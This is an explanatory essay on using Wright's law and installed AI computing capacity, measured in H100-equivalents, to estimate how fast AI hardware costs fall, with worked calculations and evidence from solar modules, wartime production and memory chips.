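# Estimating the fall in AI hardware costs from installed computing capacity with Wright's law

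## Wright's law, H100-equivalents and the basic calculation

Wright's law is the hypothesis that the unit cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. Theodore Paul Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed it in 1936 to describe the cost of building airplanes. Researchers have since fitted the same curve to many other technologies. Forecasters now apply it to the chips that train and run AI systems, using the growth of the world's AI computing capacity to estimate how fast that capacity gets cheaper.

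The calculation estimates how the cost of a fixed amount of computing power changes over time. If a company can buy a certain amount for $100 million today, the same amount would cost about $53 million in two years, assuming that capacity keeps growing at its recent rate and that the cost falls by 20% per doubling, as Wright found for aircraft labor. This cost can fall even while total spending on AI soars or individual chips become more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI and its hardware, found in its price records that chip prices have risen from one generation to the next, but performance has risen faster. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty lies in the inputs.

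### The unit of capacity

AI accelerators are processors specialized for the arithmetic that AI models run on. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium series as prominent examples. These chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is not very useful, so analysts convert the counts into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

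Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of sales estimates, bases the conversion on specification sheets. It divides each chip type's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a coarse format that the major labs now use widely. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion such operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Among weaker chips, Epoch AI's production table puts the A100, the H100's predecessor, at about 0.32 H100e, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, at about 0.15.

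A specification sheet gives a chip's maximum performance, and real workloads fall short of it by amounts that depend on memory, networking and software. The way capacity is measured can also change the growth rate. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6-fold, but growth in capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks on their own) at 4.6-fold. The cost of an H100-equivalent may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of the work users want done.

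A total in H100-equivalents rises both when factories make more chips and when each chip becomes more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Wright measured production by counting airplanes, but a count of H100-equivalents already includes some of the technical progress, which then appears again as a lower cost per H100-equivalent. A percentage fall in cost measured per doubling of chips therefore does not apply to doublings of H100-equivalents.

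### Wright's airplanes

Wright began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922 and published the results in 1936 as "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". Later writers remember the paper for its finding that the labor needed per airplane fell by 20% each time the number of airplanes built doubled.

Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a thesis for the US Air Force Institute of Technology, explains that Wright's formula described the cumulative average, which is the mean labor over all the airplanes built so far. If the first airplane takes 100,000 hours and the second brings this average down by a fifth, the first two average 80,000 hours, so the second took only 60,000. J. R. Crawford, who worked from aircraft data from the Second World War, held instead that the hours for each successive unit follow the curve, so the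 second airplane takes 80,000 hours.

For AI chips, it makes little difference whether Wright's law is applied to the average labor per unit or the labor for the next unit. If the average falls as X^(-b), where X is the number built and b is a constant, total labor grows as X^(1-b). Once X is large, the next unit takes very nearly (1 - b) times the average, so both fall by the same percentage with each doubling of X. The constant factor between them cancels in any comparison between two dates.

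In his 1936 paper, Wright found that material and overhead costs also fell with quantity, so the savings did not come only from workers getting faster. But his derivation assumed that the manufacturer makes no major changes during construction. Wright also indicated that the slope of the total cost curve changed at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th airplane, which Colasuonno reads as a function with four separate segments. So even in the original case, the percentage fall in cost was not constant over the whole range.

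The assumption of an unchanging design is false for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely displaced the H100 and H200. Most of the gain in computing per dollar comes from such new generations, so applying Wright's law here means treating successive designs as one product. Analysts do this for other technologies too, and it may work, but Wright's airplane data are not evidence that it does.

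### The formula

The modern form of the law applies directly to unit cost:

C = C0 (X/X0)^(-b)

Here X0 is cumulative production at the starting date, meaning everything ever made up to then, and C0 is the unit cost at that date. X and C are the same quantities at a later date. The learning exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. When cumulative production doubles, X/X0 equals 2 and unit cost falls to 2^(-b) of its old level. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on investing in technologies that follow such curves, calls this fraction the progress ratio and the percentage decline, 1 - 2^(-b), the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32. In the older literature, an "80% curve" has a progress ratio of 80%, and therefore a learning rate of 20%.

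Taking logarithms of both sides gives log C = log C0 - b log(X/X0). On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line with slope -b.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives a causal explanation for Wright's law in which cumulative production measures experience, firms that gain experience improve the technology, and the improvements reduce its cost. The paper uses "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. Drawing an experience curve for AI chips requires only data on cost and cumulative production. Whether the curve follows a power law has to be tested, and a good fit would still not prove that experience caused the fall in cost.

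### From sevenfold growth to a fall in cost

The calculation starts from capacity growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. If it grows at the same rate for a second year, capacity increases by a factor of 2.6 × 2.6 = 6.76 over the two years, or roughly sevenfold.

The next step is to express sevenfold growth in doublings. Three doublings would make eightfold, so the answer is a little under three: the base-2 logarithm of 7 is 2.81. At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling leaves 80% of the cost, and 2.81 doublings leave

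0.8^2.81 = 0.53

or 53% of the starting cost. That is a fall of 47%. The unrounded growth factor of 6.76 gives 46%, a difference too small to worry about given everything else that is uncertain. Multiplying 20% by 2.81 would give a fall of 56%, which is wrong, because each cut applies to a cost that earlier cuts have already reduced.

The same steps for other learning rates give these results:

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Cost left after two years | Fall over two years | Equivalent fall per year |
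|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 74% | 26% | 14% |
| 15% | 0.23 | 63% | 37% | 20% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 53% | 47% | 27% |
| 30% | 0.51 | 37% | 63% | 39% |

By Epoch AI's measurements, the amount of computing that a dollar of chip spending buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the price of computing falls 55% in two years, which is between the last two rows.

Wright's law is hard to distinguish from the rival time-trend model using the last column of the table. When capacity grows at a steady rate, both predict that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, though the time-trend model predicts this regardless of how much is produced.

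### Cumulative production and installed capacity

X in the formula is cumulative production, which can only rise. Installed capacity is the computing power in service at a given date. It leaves out chips that owners have retired and chips that have reached a buyer but are not yet running in a data center.

Cumulative production and installed capacity can differ widely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to get from delivery to operation, about 16 million of those were running by then. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were. It is not always clear which quantity a published total measures. Epoch AI's sales totals count chips delivered, with no explicit deduction for retirements, so they are closer to cumulative production, which is the quantity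 Wright's law uses, than to installed capacity. However, they miss early output because the records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other designers.

Using installed capacity instead of cumulative production currently makes little difference to the calculation. The formula uses only the ratio X/X0, so if installed capacity is a constant share of cumulative production, the share cancels. Steady growth keeps that share constant. For example, if cumulative production grows 2.6-fold every year and every chip lasts four years, chips more than four years old always make up 1/2.6^4, or about 2%, of everything ever made. A fixed installation delay also cancels, because it shifts the whole curve to a later date without changing its steepness.

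If growth were slower, installed capacity would no longer closely track cumulative production. If the cumulative total grew by only 20% a year, with the same four-year lifetime, almost half of all chips ever made would be retired. If sales leveled off, installed capacity would stop growing once retirements matched new deliveries, while cumulative production kept rising. A calculation based on installed capacity would then predict no further fall in costs, even though Wright's law would still predict one.

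Headlines about growth often refer to a third quantity, additions, meaning the capacity that makers sell in a single quarter or year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This rate is close to 2.6 because cumulative production grows at the same rate as production when production grows at a steady exponential rate, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows. After a sudden surge, the two rates differ for a while. Additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and two years later the accumulated stock was still growing a little faster than yearly additions. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

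### What the answer depends on

Published growth figures vary with the period and the companies they cover. Epoch AI's older series gives 2.3-fold a year for Nvidia's chips alone since 2019, and its broader one gives 3.3-fold for all the major designers since 2022. Over two years these compound to about 5.3-fold and 10.9-fold. At a learning rate of 20%, the resulting falls in cost are 42% and 54%. These are closer together than the growth figures because the formula depends on the number of doublings, and the larger figure contains only about one more doubling than the smaller.

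The result is more sensitive to the learning rate. With growth held at sevenfold, raising the learning rate from 10% to 30% increases the two-year fall from 26% to 63%. The 20% in the worked example is Wright's figure for hours of labor in aircraft factories. There is no particular reason for it to hold for chips, whose learning rate has to be estimated from chip data.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that production causes the fall in cost, but the numbers in the table would be the same if this were false. Chip designers might have made much the same progress at half the sales volume because research moved on. In that case, a slump in chip sales would not slow the decline in costs, although the formula would predict that it does.

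## Theory: why production might lower cost, and why the data cannot easily show it

Economists call the causal version of Wright's law "learning by doing". Firms get better at making a product by making it, which lowers its cost. This could happen with AI chips in several known ways. Showing that it did happen is much harder, because steady growth in production and a steady fall in cost form the same curve whether or not one causes the other.

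### Arrow's model

Kenneth Arrow gave learning by doing its standard form in his 1962 paper "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing". Growth theory at the time treated technical progress as a function of time, as the time-trend model does. In *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos quotes Arrow's complaint that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and, worse, give policymakers nothing to act on. Arrow was struck by Wright's finding that the hours needed for the Nth airframe fall as N^(-1/3), a learning rate of about 21%, and built a similar curve into a model of a whole economy.

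In Arrow's model, each new machine embodies what its makers knew when they built it, and it does not improve afterwards. The labor it needs per unit of output is proportional to G^(-n), where G is its serial number (the number of machines built up to that point) and n corresponds to the learning exponent b. Arrow measured experience by cumulative gross investment, which still counts scrapped machines, so it corresponds to cumulative production rather than installed capacity.

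Arrow's account suits AI chips better than Wright's in one respect: it fits a series of changing designs, whereas Wright assumed a fixed airplane. Arrow held that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones, and that each new machine changes the conditions of production enough to create new problems. But he assumed that investment creates knowledge and did not test this.

It also leaves out progress from sources other than past production. *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*, a 1997 book by the economist Robert Solow, adds a second process to Arrow's. Continuous improvement still depends on investment, but separate innovations arrive at random, and each one abruptly lowers the labor requirement. A new generation of chips may well combine both processes, in which case only part of its lower cost is due to past production.

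### How making more chips could lower their cost

The best-documented way production can lower cost is by raising yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A factory makes many copies of a chip on each wafer, a disc of silicon, and discards those that fail testing. The wafer costs the same however many chips work, so doubling the yield halves the wafer cost of each working chip. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of output can be faulty when a chip first goes into production, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10%. They cite an estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

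Yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips, uses a standard formula:

Yield = (1 + DS/c)^(-c)

Here D is the number of defects per unit of area, S is the area of the chip and c is a constant that reflects how defects cluster. Reducing defects lowers the cost of large chips, such as those used for AI, by a greater percentage than that of small ones. Suppose c is 10 and engineers reduce defects from 0.3 to 0.1 per square centimeter. The yield of a chip of one square centimeter rises from 74% to 91%, which cuts the wafer cost per working chip by 18%. For a chip of eight square centimeters, about the size of the one in an H100, yield rises from 12% to 46% and the cost falls by 75%.

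But yield cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 10% to 90% cuts the wafer cost per working chip ninefold, about as much as ten doublings of cumulative production would at a learning rate of 20%. A factory that has reached 90% can cut that cost by at most another 10%, however many more chips it makes. Costs can then keep following Wright's law only if savings come from elsewhere, such as a new manufacturing process.

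Higher volume does not automatically raise yields. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the learning curve in chip factories comes from deliberate work to raise yields and reduce costs, and that some of the knowledge is lost when a process moves to a different production environment. Jovanovic (1995) argues more generally that much apparent learning by doing results from costly investments, which firms concentrate at the start of a new process or product. Volume still matters because engineers need production runs to study, but a firm that doubled its output without deliberate work to improve the process might save very little.

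When a total combines several generations of AI chips, it matters a great deal whether experience with one generation makes the next one cheaper. Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips sold between 1974 and 1992. Within a generation, costs fell by an average of 20% per doubling. Experience carried over only weakly from one generation to the next, and the effect was marginally significant in two of the seven. If AI chips behave the same way, the relevant total drops back to near zero with each new generation.

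Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, reach a different conclusion about foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other firms. Using 17,089 survey responses about wafer orders from 2004 to 2019, they estimated that the learning rate is around 22% and that experience in one technology also lowers the cost of others. This study is closer to the case of AI because AI processors come from foundries and the data exclude memory chips. One weakness is that the survey identifies each foundry's country but not the foundry, so the model treats each country as a single producer. Both studies infer costs from prices and count physical chips or wafers, not H100-equivalents.

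Higher production can also lower the average cost per chip by spreading fixed costs over more chips. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) separates the recurring cost of making chips from the one-off costs of designing the chip and making the set of masks that factories use to print its circuits. If the one-off costs total F, each chip costs v to make, and the firm sells N chips, the average cost is v + F/N.

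Suppose a hypothetical chip has one-off costs of $500 million and costs $3,000 per unit to manufacture. The average cost is $8,000 if the firm sells 100,000 chips and $5,500 if it sells 200,000, a fall of 31%. Going from one million to two million lowers the average only from $3,500 to $3,250, or 7%. The percentage saving per doubling shrinks as sales grow, so spreading one-off costs does not by itself produce Wright's law. The next design also brings new one-off costs.

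Factories are another fixed cost. Goldberg and colleagues note that foundries pool orders from many designers to gain economies of scale. An AI chip can thus become cheaper to make because phone makers order more chips. These savings depend on the factory's current output, so they can reverse if orders fall. Wright's law cannot represent this, because cumulative production never falls.

Sales can also lower costs by paying for research. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* suggests an alternative interpretation of cumulative production along these lines, in which it may indicate how much profit a technology can earn and therefore how much effort firms put into improving it. Some evidence for this comes from a study of the chemical industry, described by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, in which cost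 tracked experience most closely for products that had their own research projects. If sales lower costs mainly by paying for research, then revenue and expected revenue matter, not the number of chips. A firm that expects a boom can begin the research years before it sells the chips, so cost may respond to a change in expectations long before cumulative production does.

### Progress that does not depend on AI chip volume

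Much of the improvement in AI chips comes from smaller transistors. According to Goldberg and colleagues, reducing the width of a chip's lines by 30% roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area. Foundries developed the manufacturing processes that make this possible for phones and personal computers as well as for AI. TSMC, the leading foundry, supplies Apple as well as Nvidia. Much of this progress would therefore probably have happened even if far fewer AI chips had been made. This argument gets weaker as AI takes a larger share of foundry orders, because AI sales then pay for more of the next process.

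Low-precision number formats provide a different sort of gain. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and the H100's peak rate is about twice as high in the 8-bit format. When developers found ways to train and run models with 8-bit numbers, they could get up to twice as much computing from the same chip, without any improvement in the factory. Demand for AI encouraged the change, but the change did not depend on manufacturers having made a particular number of chips. The gain cannot be repeated indefinitely, because each shorter format represents numbers less accurately. A move from 8-bit to 4-bit formats would not appear in a count of H100-equivalents based on 8-bit operations.

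### Why steady growth looks like Wright's law

Even if all of the fall in cost came from such outside progress, a chart of cost against cumulative production could follow Wright's law exactly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* credits this observation to Sahal (1979).

Let cost fall at a constant rate m and cumulative production grow at a constant rate g, for unrelated reasons. After t years,

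C = C0 e^(-mt)

X = X0 e^(gt)

The second equation can be solved for time, which gives t = ln(X/X0)/g. Substituting this into the first gives

C = C0 (X/X0)^(-m/g)

This is Wright's law with a learning exponent of m/g. The derivation never assumes that production affects cost.

For example, suppose cumulative production grows 2.6-fold a year, so g is ln 2.6, or 0.96. Suppose also that outside research cuts costs by 20% a year, so m is 0.22. The exponent is then 0.23, and an analyst would find a learning rate of 15% with a perfect fit, even though nobody had learned anything from making chips.

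The two models give different forecasts once growth changes. If cumulative production slowed to 1.3-fold growth a year, Wright's law with this exponent would predict that costs fall by 6% a year, while the time-trend model would still predict 20%. Over five years, costs would fall by 26% under Wright's law and 67% under the time trend, and the past data would support both forecasts equally well.

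Counting in H100-equivalents can create a learning rate in a similar way. Suppose the number of chips made doubles every year, each year's chips are 1.3 times as powerful as the last year's, and the price per chip stays the same. Capacity then grows 2.6-fold a year, and the price of an H100-equivalent falls by 23%. An analyst would find a learning rate of 17%, even if every improvement came from outside the AI chip industry.

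Fluctuations in production growth could in principle help to separate the models, but adding up past production smooths out much of the variation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* shows that the variance of growth in cumulative production approximately equals the variance of growth in production times tanh(g/2). For a product growing 5% a year, about a sixth of the standard deviation remains, compared with about two-thirds at 2.6-fold growth. Fast growth therefore makes AI chips a better test case than most products, though their sales records cover only a few years.

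Adding a time trend to the regression does not solve the problem. If time and the logarithm of cumulative production rise almost in step, the regression cannot reliably divide the fall in cost between them. Irwin and Klenow mention a 1992 study by Gruber that found no significant learning in memory chips once it included time and current output. That could mean there was no learning, or that the data could not show it.

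### Cheaper chips also raise sales

Buyers purchase more computing when it gets cheaper, so causation can also run from cost to production. The examples so far have ignored this by treating sales as independent of cost. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks) lists this reverse causality and omitted causes of progress as reasons why estimated learning rates may be biased.

Lafond and colleagues set out a simple model by the economist William Nordhaus that combines the two problems. Cost falls with experience, according to a true learning exponent b, and also falls at a rate a because of outside progress. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons other than price. It also responds to price with an elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% lower price raises the quantity sold by about ε percent. If price equals cost and production grows steadily, the exponent that an analyst would measure is

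measured exponent = (a + bd) / (aε + d)

This equals the true exponent only if there is no outside progress. Suppose the elasticity is 1.8, the baseline that Irwin and Klenow use for memory chips, outside progress cuts costs by 18% a year (a = 0.2), and demand grows by 35% a year at a constant price (d = 0.3). The analyst then measures a learning rate of 19% if the true rate is zero, and 23% if it is 10%. In this example, a measured learning rate of around 20% gives very little information about how much firms learn from production.

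Reverse causation also undermines the obvious remedy of looking for periods when growth changed. Suppose an unexpected technical advance makes chips cheaper and sales then rise quickly. Production grows faster while costs fall unusually fast, as Wright's law predicts, but the advance caused both changes. A useful test needs sales to change for a reason unrelated to cost. This is why Lafond and colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War, when military needs drove demand and output rose sharply before falling. AI chip sales have had no change so clearly unrelated to cost, although new export rules or a sudden shift in investors' enthusiasm might provide a partial test.

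### Where to start counting

Applying Wright's law also requires a figure for total production before the records begin. For AI chips, that figure depends on which earlier products count as experience. An analyst could count only AI accelerators, all graphics chips (from which Nvidia's AI chips developed), or every semiconductor ever made.

The choice can greatly change the learning rate. In the invented example below, the cost of computing halves in two years, and the totals are in millions of a common unit. The last column shows each fitted curve's projection for the following two years, assuming factories add the same amounts again.

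| What counts as experience | Total at start | Total after two years | Doublings | Learning rate | Further fall in cost over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 3 | 21 | 2.81 | 22% | 20% |
| All graphics chips and accelerators | 20 | 40 | 1.00 | 50% | 33% |
| All semiconductors | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.26 | 93% | 44% |

All three counts fit the same halving in cost, and each would predict another halving if its total grew by the same factor again. Their forecasts differ when additions level off. The larger the starting total, the less a few years of flat sales affect its growth rate, so the forecast stays closer to a time trend. A learning rate therefore makes sense only with the count used to estimate it. Applying the 22% rate from the first row to growth in all semiconductors would predict almost no fall in cost.

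Researchers usually have to assume how much was produced before the data begin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* assumes that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data, so the earlier total equals the first recorded year's production divided by the annual growth rate. For a product growing 2.6-fold a year, or 160%, that is only about 63% of the first year's production, but for slow-growing products it is many years' worth. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, and the paper's fitted exponent for milk is 2.59, equivalent to a learning rate of 83%. This rate is high because total milk production takes so long to double, and it is unlikely to mean that dairy farmers learn much faster than chip makers.

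Lafond and colleagues could not assume steady growth for wartime production, so they estimated earlier experience from historical records. American factories built about 300,000 aircraft during the war and 60,000 before it, a ratio of 0.2. They applied this ratio to every model, so they assumed that the P-61 Black Widow, with 680 built during the war, started with experience from building 136 earlier planes. This adjustment is reasonable because a new model draws on experience with older ones, but how much experience to count is a judgment.

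The mechanisms that could lower costs also differ in where experience starts. For yield, the relevant experience comes from making any chips on the same manufacturing process, including phone chips, and perhaps from earlier processes too. Design costs start again with every new chip. Even within one process, it is unclear whose production to count. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a competitor. Goldberg and colleagues found much smaller learning effects when they left out experience gained in other countries. A worldwide total of AI accelerators is convenient because analysts can estimate it, but none of these mechanisms implies that it is the right measure of experience.

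## Tests on other technologies: how well the law has predicted costs

The standard test of a cost formula is hindcasting. An analyst picks a year in the past, fits the formula to the data available by then, forecasts later costs and compares the forecasts with what happened. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the complete record, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can match past data closely and still forecast badly. Researchers have made thousands of these forecasts for several dozen technologies. Wright's law has done well, but the time-trend model has done almost as well.

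### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on the cost records of 62 technologies. The records ran for 10 to 39 years and covered chemicals, energy, computer hardware and a few other products, such as beer. Each formula predicts unit cost from a different quantity or pair of quantities:

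| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Lagged Wright's law | Cumulative production up to the year before | Close to Wright's law |
| Time-trend model | Calendar year | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
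| Nordhaus | Calendar year and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

The team dropped the Nordhaus formula from the final comparison because it fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting. It is the only one of the six formulas that tries to separate the effect of learning from progress that would have happened anyway.

For the other five formulas, the analysis covered 37,745 forecast errors, each measured as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. The square root of this difference started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each year ahead that the formulas forecast. If the logarithms are base 10, as they appear to be, a typical forecast was off by about 12% after two years, 50% after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

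These errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Wright's law and the time-trend model had especially similar errors because cumulative production had grown at a roughly steady rate for almost every product, and under steady growth the two make the same predictions.

Goddard's formula, which uses only annual production, also predicted costs almost as well as Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues took this as evidence that economies of scale matter as well as learning. They could not separate the two effects well with their data, because annual production rarely fell by much. If it had, Goddard's formula would have predicted rising costs, while Wright's law would have predicted a continued but slower decline.

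The comparison also gave Wright's law an advantage that real forecasters do not have. The law predicts cost from cumulative production, and the test used the production that actually followed. The time-trend model needs only the date, but anyone who uses Wright's law to forecast the cost of AI chips in 2028 also has to forecast how many chips companies will make by then, which adds a second source of error.

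*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2021 comparison of both models with expert forecasts for six energy technologies. The models and the experts all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### How error grows with the forecast horizon

An average over 62 technologies gives little idea of how uncertain a forecast for one of them is. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this, using the time-trend model. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The analyst estimates the average change from the last m yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

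K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term, τ, comes from the new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecast repeats every year. It grows with the square of the horizon and overtakes the first term once the forecast looks further ahead than the number of yearly changes behind it.

AI chip records are only a few years long, so m = 5 is about right, or perhaps too high. The table below combines this value with the volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for three technologies. The actual cost should be within the factor shown, above or below the forecast, about two-thirds of the time.

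| Years ahead | Solar modules (K = 0.15) | Transistors (K = 0.24) | DRAM memory chips (K = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 8.0 |

Suppose an analyst forecasts that computing power worth $100 million today will cost $53 million in two years. If its price is as volatile as the price of transistors, there is about a one-in-three chance that the actual cost will be below $35 million or above $79 million. This range is a little too narrow because it treats K as known, and five yearly changes are too few to measure K well.

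AI chips are probably more volatile than solar modules. Across the 53 technologies in the study, those that improved faster also had larger random shocks, and a straight line explains 87% of the variation in the size of those shocks, K. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern beforehand. The price of AI computing has fallen by about a third a year since 2023. At that rate, the line gives a K of about 0.32, which is between the values for transistors and memory chips.

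Basing each forecast on only five yearly changes let them test the error formula on 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The formula worked well once they allowed for shocks in one year to carry over partly into the next. But they had removed 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant decline, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. The results therefore apply to technologies that keep improving over the whole record, and they may understate the risk that progress stops.

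*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* extends the method to Wright's law and tests it on 51 technologies. The expected squared error becomes

S²[τ + (τ²/m) × f²/(p² + v)]

Here S is the standard deviation of the yearly cost changes that Wright's law leaves unexplained, p is the average yearly growth of cumulative production in the past, in logarithms, f is the same average for the future, and v is the variance of past growth. If growth has been perfectly steady and continues at the same rate, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is the same as for the time-trend model.

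If growth then halves, the fraction falls to a quarter of its value, because an error in the learning exponent applies to half as many doublings. For a five-year forecast from five yearly changes, the squared error drops from 10S² to 6.25S². Past fluctuations in growth also help, since they make the exponent easier to estimate. These gains assume that Wright's law is true. If progress depends on time rather than production, a forecast from Wright's law will be too pessimistic when production growth slows, and the formula leaves out that error.

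In the hindcasts, the two models nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, most clearly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The sizes of its errors were consistent with the formula, but the paper does not test whether they would also be consistent with production having no effect on cost.

Other researchers have reached stronger conclusions for and against Wright's law. According to the same paper, Alberth (2008) found the law far better than a time trend, while Magee and colleagues (2016) found costs falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. The second result is hard to explain if experience is the main cause of progress, though counting patents is rather different from counting units produced.

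### Solar modules as a benchmark

Solar modules are the best-known success of Wright's law. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports a learning rate of 23% from a 41-year record and cites a review of earlier solar studies that found an average of 20.2%. The estimates differ partly because researchers used different price data, periods and regions.

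Total solar capacity in watts, like total AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, rises both when factories make more units and when each unit improves. So solar modules are evidence that Wright's law can hold through decades of changing designs.

The solar record does not show whether production or time predicts prices better. Cumulative production grew by about 37% a year. If that growth continued, Wright's law and the time-trend model would give almost identical forecasts, with prices falling by about 11% a year. The margin of error is only slightly smaller for Wright's law.

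Nagy and colleagues noted that solar costs had risen in the years before their study, partly because materials became more expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. A learning rate estimated from those years alone would have been much too low, or even negative. AI chip records are short enough that a temporary shortage could distort the estimate in the same way.

### Wartime production: a test of cause

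American military production in the Second World War comes closest to testing whether experience causes costs to fall, because battlefield needs drove demand and output did not rise steadily over time. Lafond and colleagues used it to estimate how much of the fall in costs came from experience and how much from the passage of time.

Ford started producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 vehicles a month that September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The hours of labor per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously, even as monthly output dropped. Wright's law predicts this because cumulative production was still rising. A theory based only on the scale of current output would predict that hours increased as output fell.

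For the full analysis, they assembled three sets of data:

- labor hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, often month by month;
- unit costs for 523 military products, each with one early and one late figure;
- monthly price indices for contracts in different branches of the War Department.

They then fitted a model in which the monthly change in the logarithm of cost equals a constant plus the experience coefficient times the change in the logarithm of cumulative production. The constant represents progress unrelated to experience with the product. Dividing it by the average monthly decline in cost gives the share of the decline due to time. Labor hours, for example, fell by an average of 6.6% a month, and the constant was 2.2%, so time accounts for a third of the fall and experience for the rest.

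| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 16% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This is the best evidence here that production lowers costs. It also means that the usual calculation, which attributes the entire fall to production, would have overstated the effect of making more units.

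The three datasets support this conclusion to different degrees. The result for labor hours held up in a range of alternative models, but labor is only part of total cost, and wartime factories also acquired more machinery, which reduces hours without necessarily reducing total cost. The contract data are weaker evidence, because the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant once the model included a time trend, and it disappeared when each branch had its own trend.

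The split also depends on how much experience factories had before the war. The team tried a wide range of assumptions and found that time's share exceeded about 70% only under implausible ones. They had no product-level data on research spending, which could have contributed to both parts of the decline.

Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, while AI chip companies replace their designs every year or two. Better designs could increase the share of progress that depends on time, because engineers can develop them while production of the old chip is flat. They could also increase the effect of sales, which pay for the engineers. The wartime study cannot show which effect is larger.

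### Memory chips and transistors

Semiconductor studies are closer to the case of AI, but their learning rates vary widely depending on what they count. The industry's usual figure was long 28% per doubling. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1979 US Commerce Department report, which used data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter to compare average prices and total output of integrated circuits from 1964 to 1975. The comparison did not control for other factors, apparently left out production in Japan and Europe, and covered only the technology's early years.

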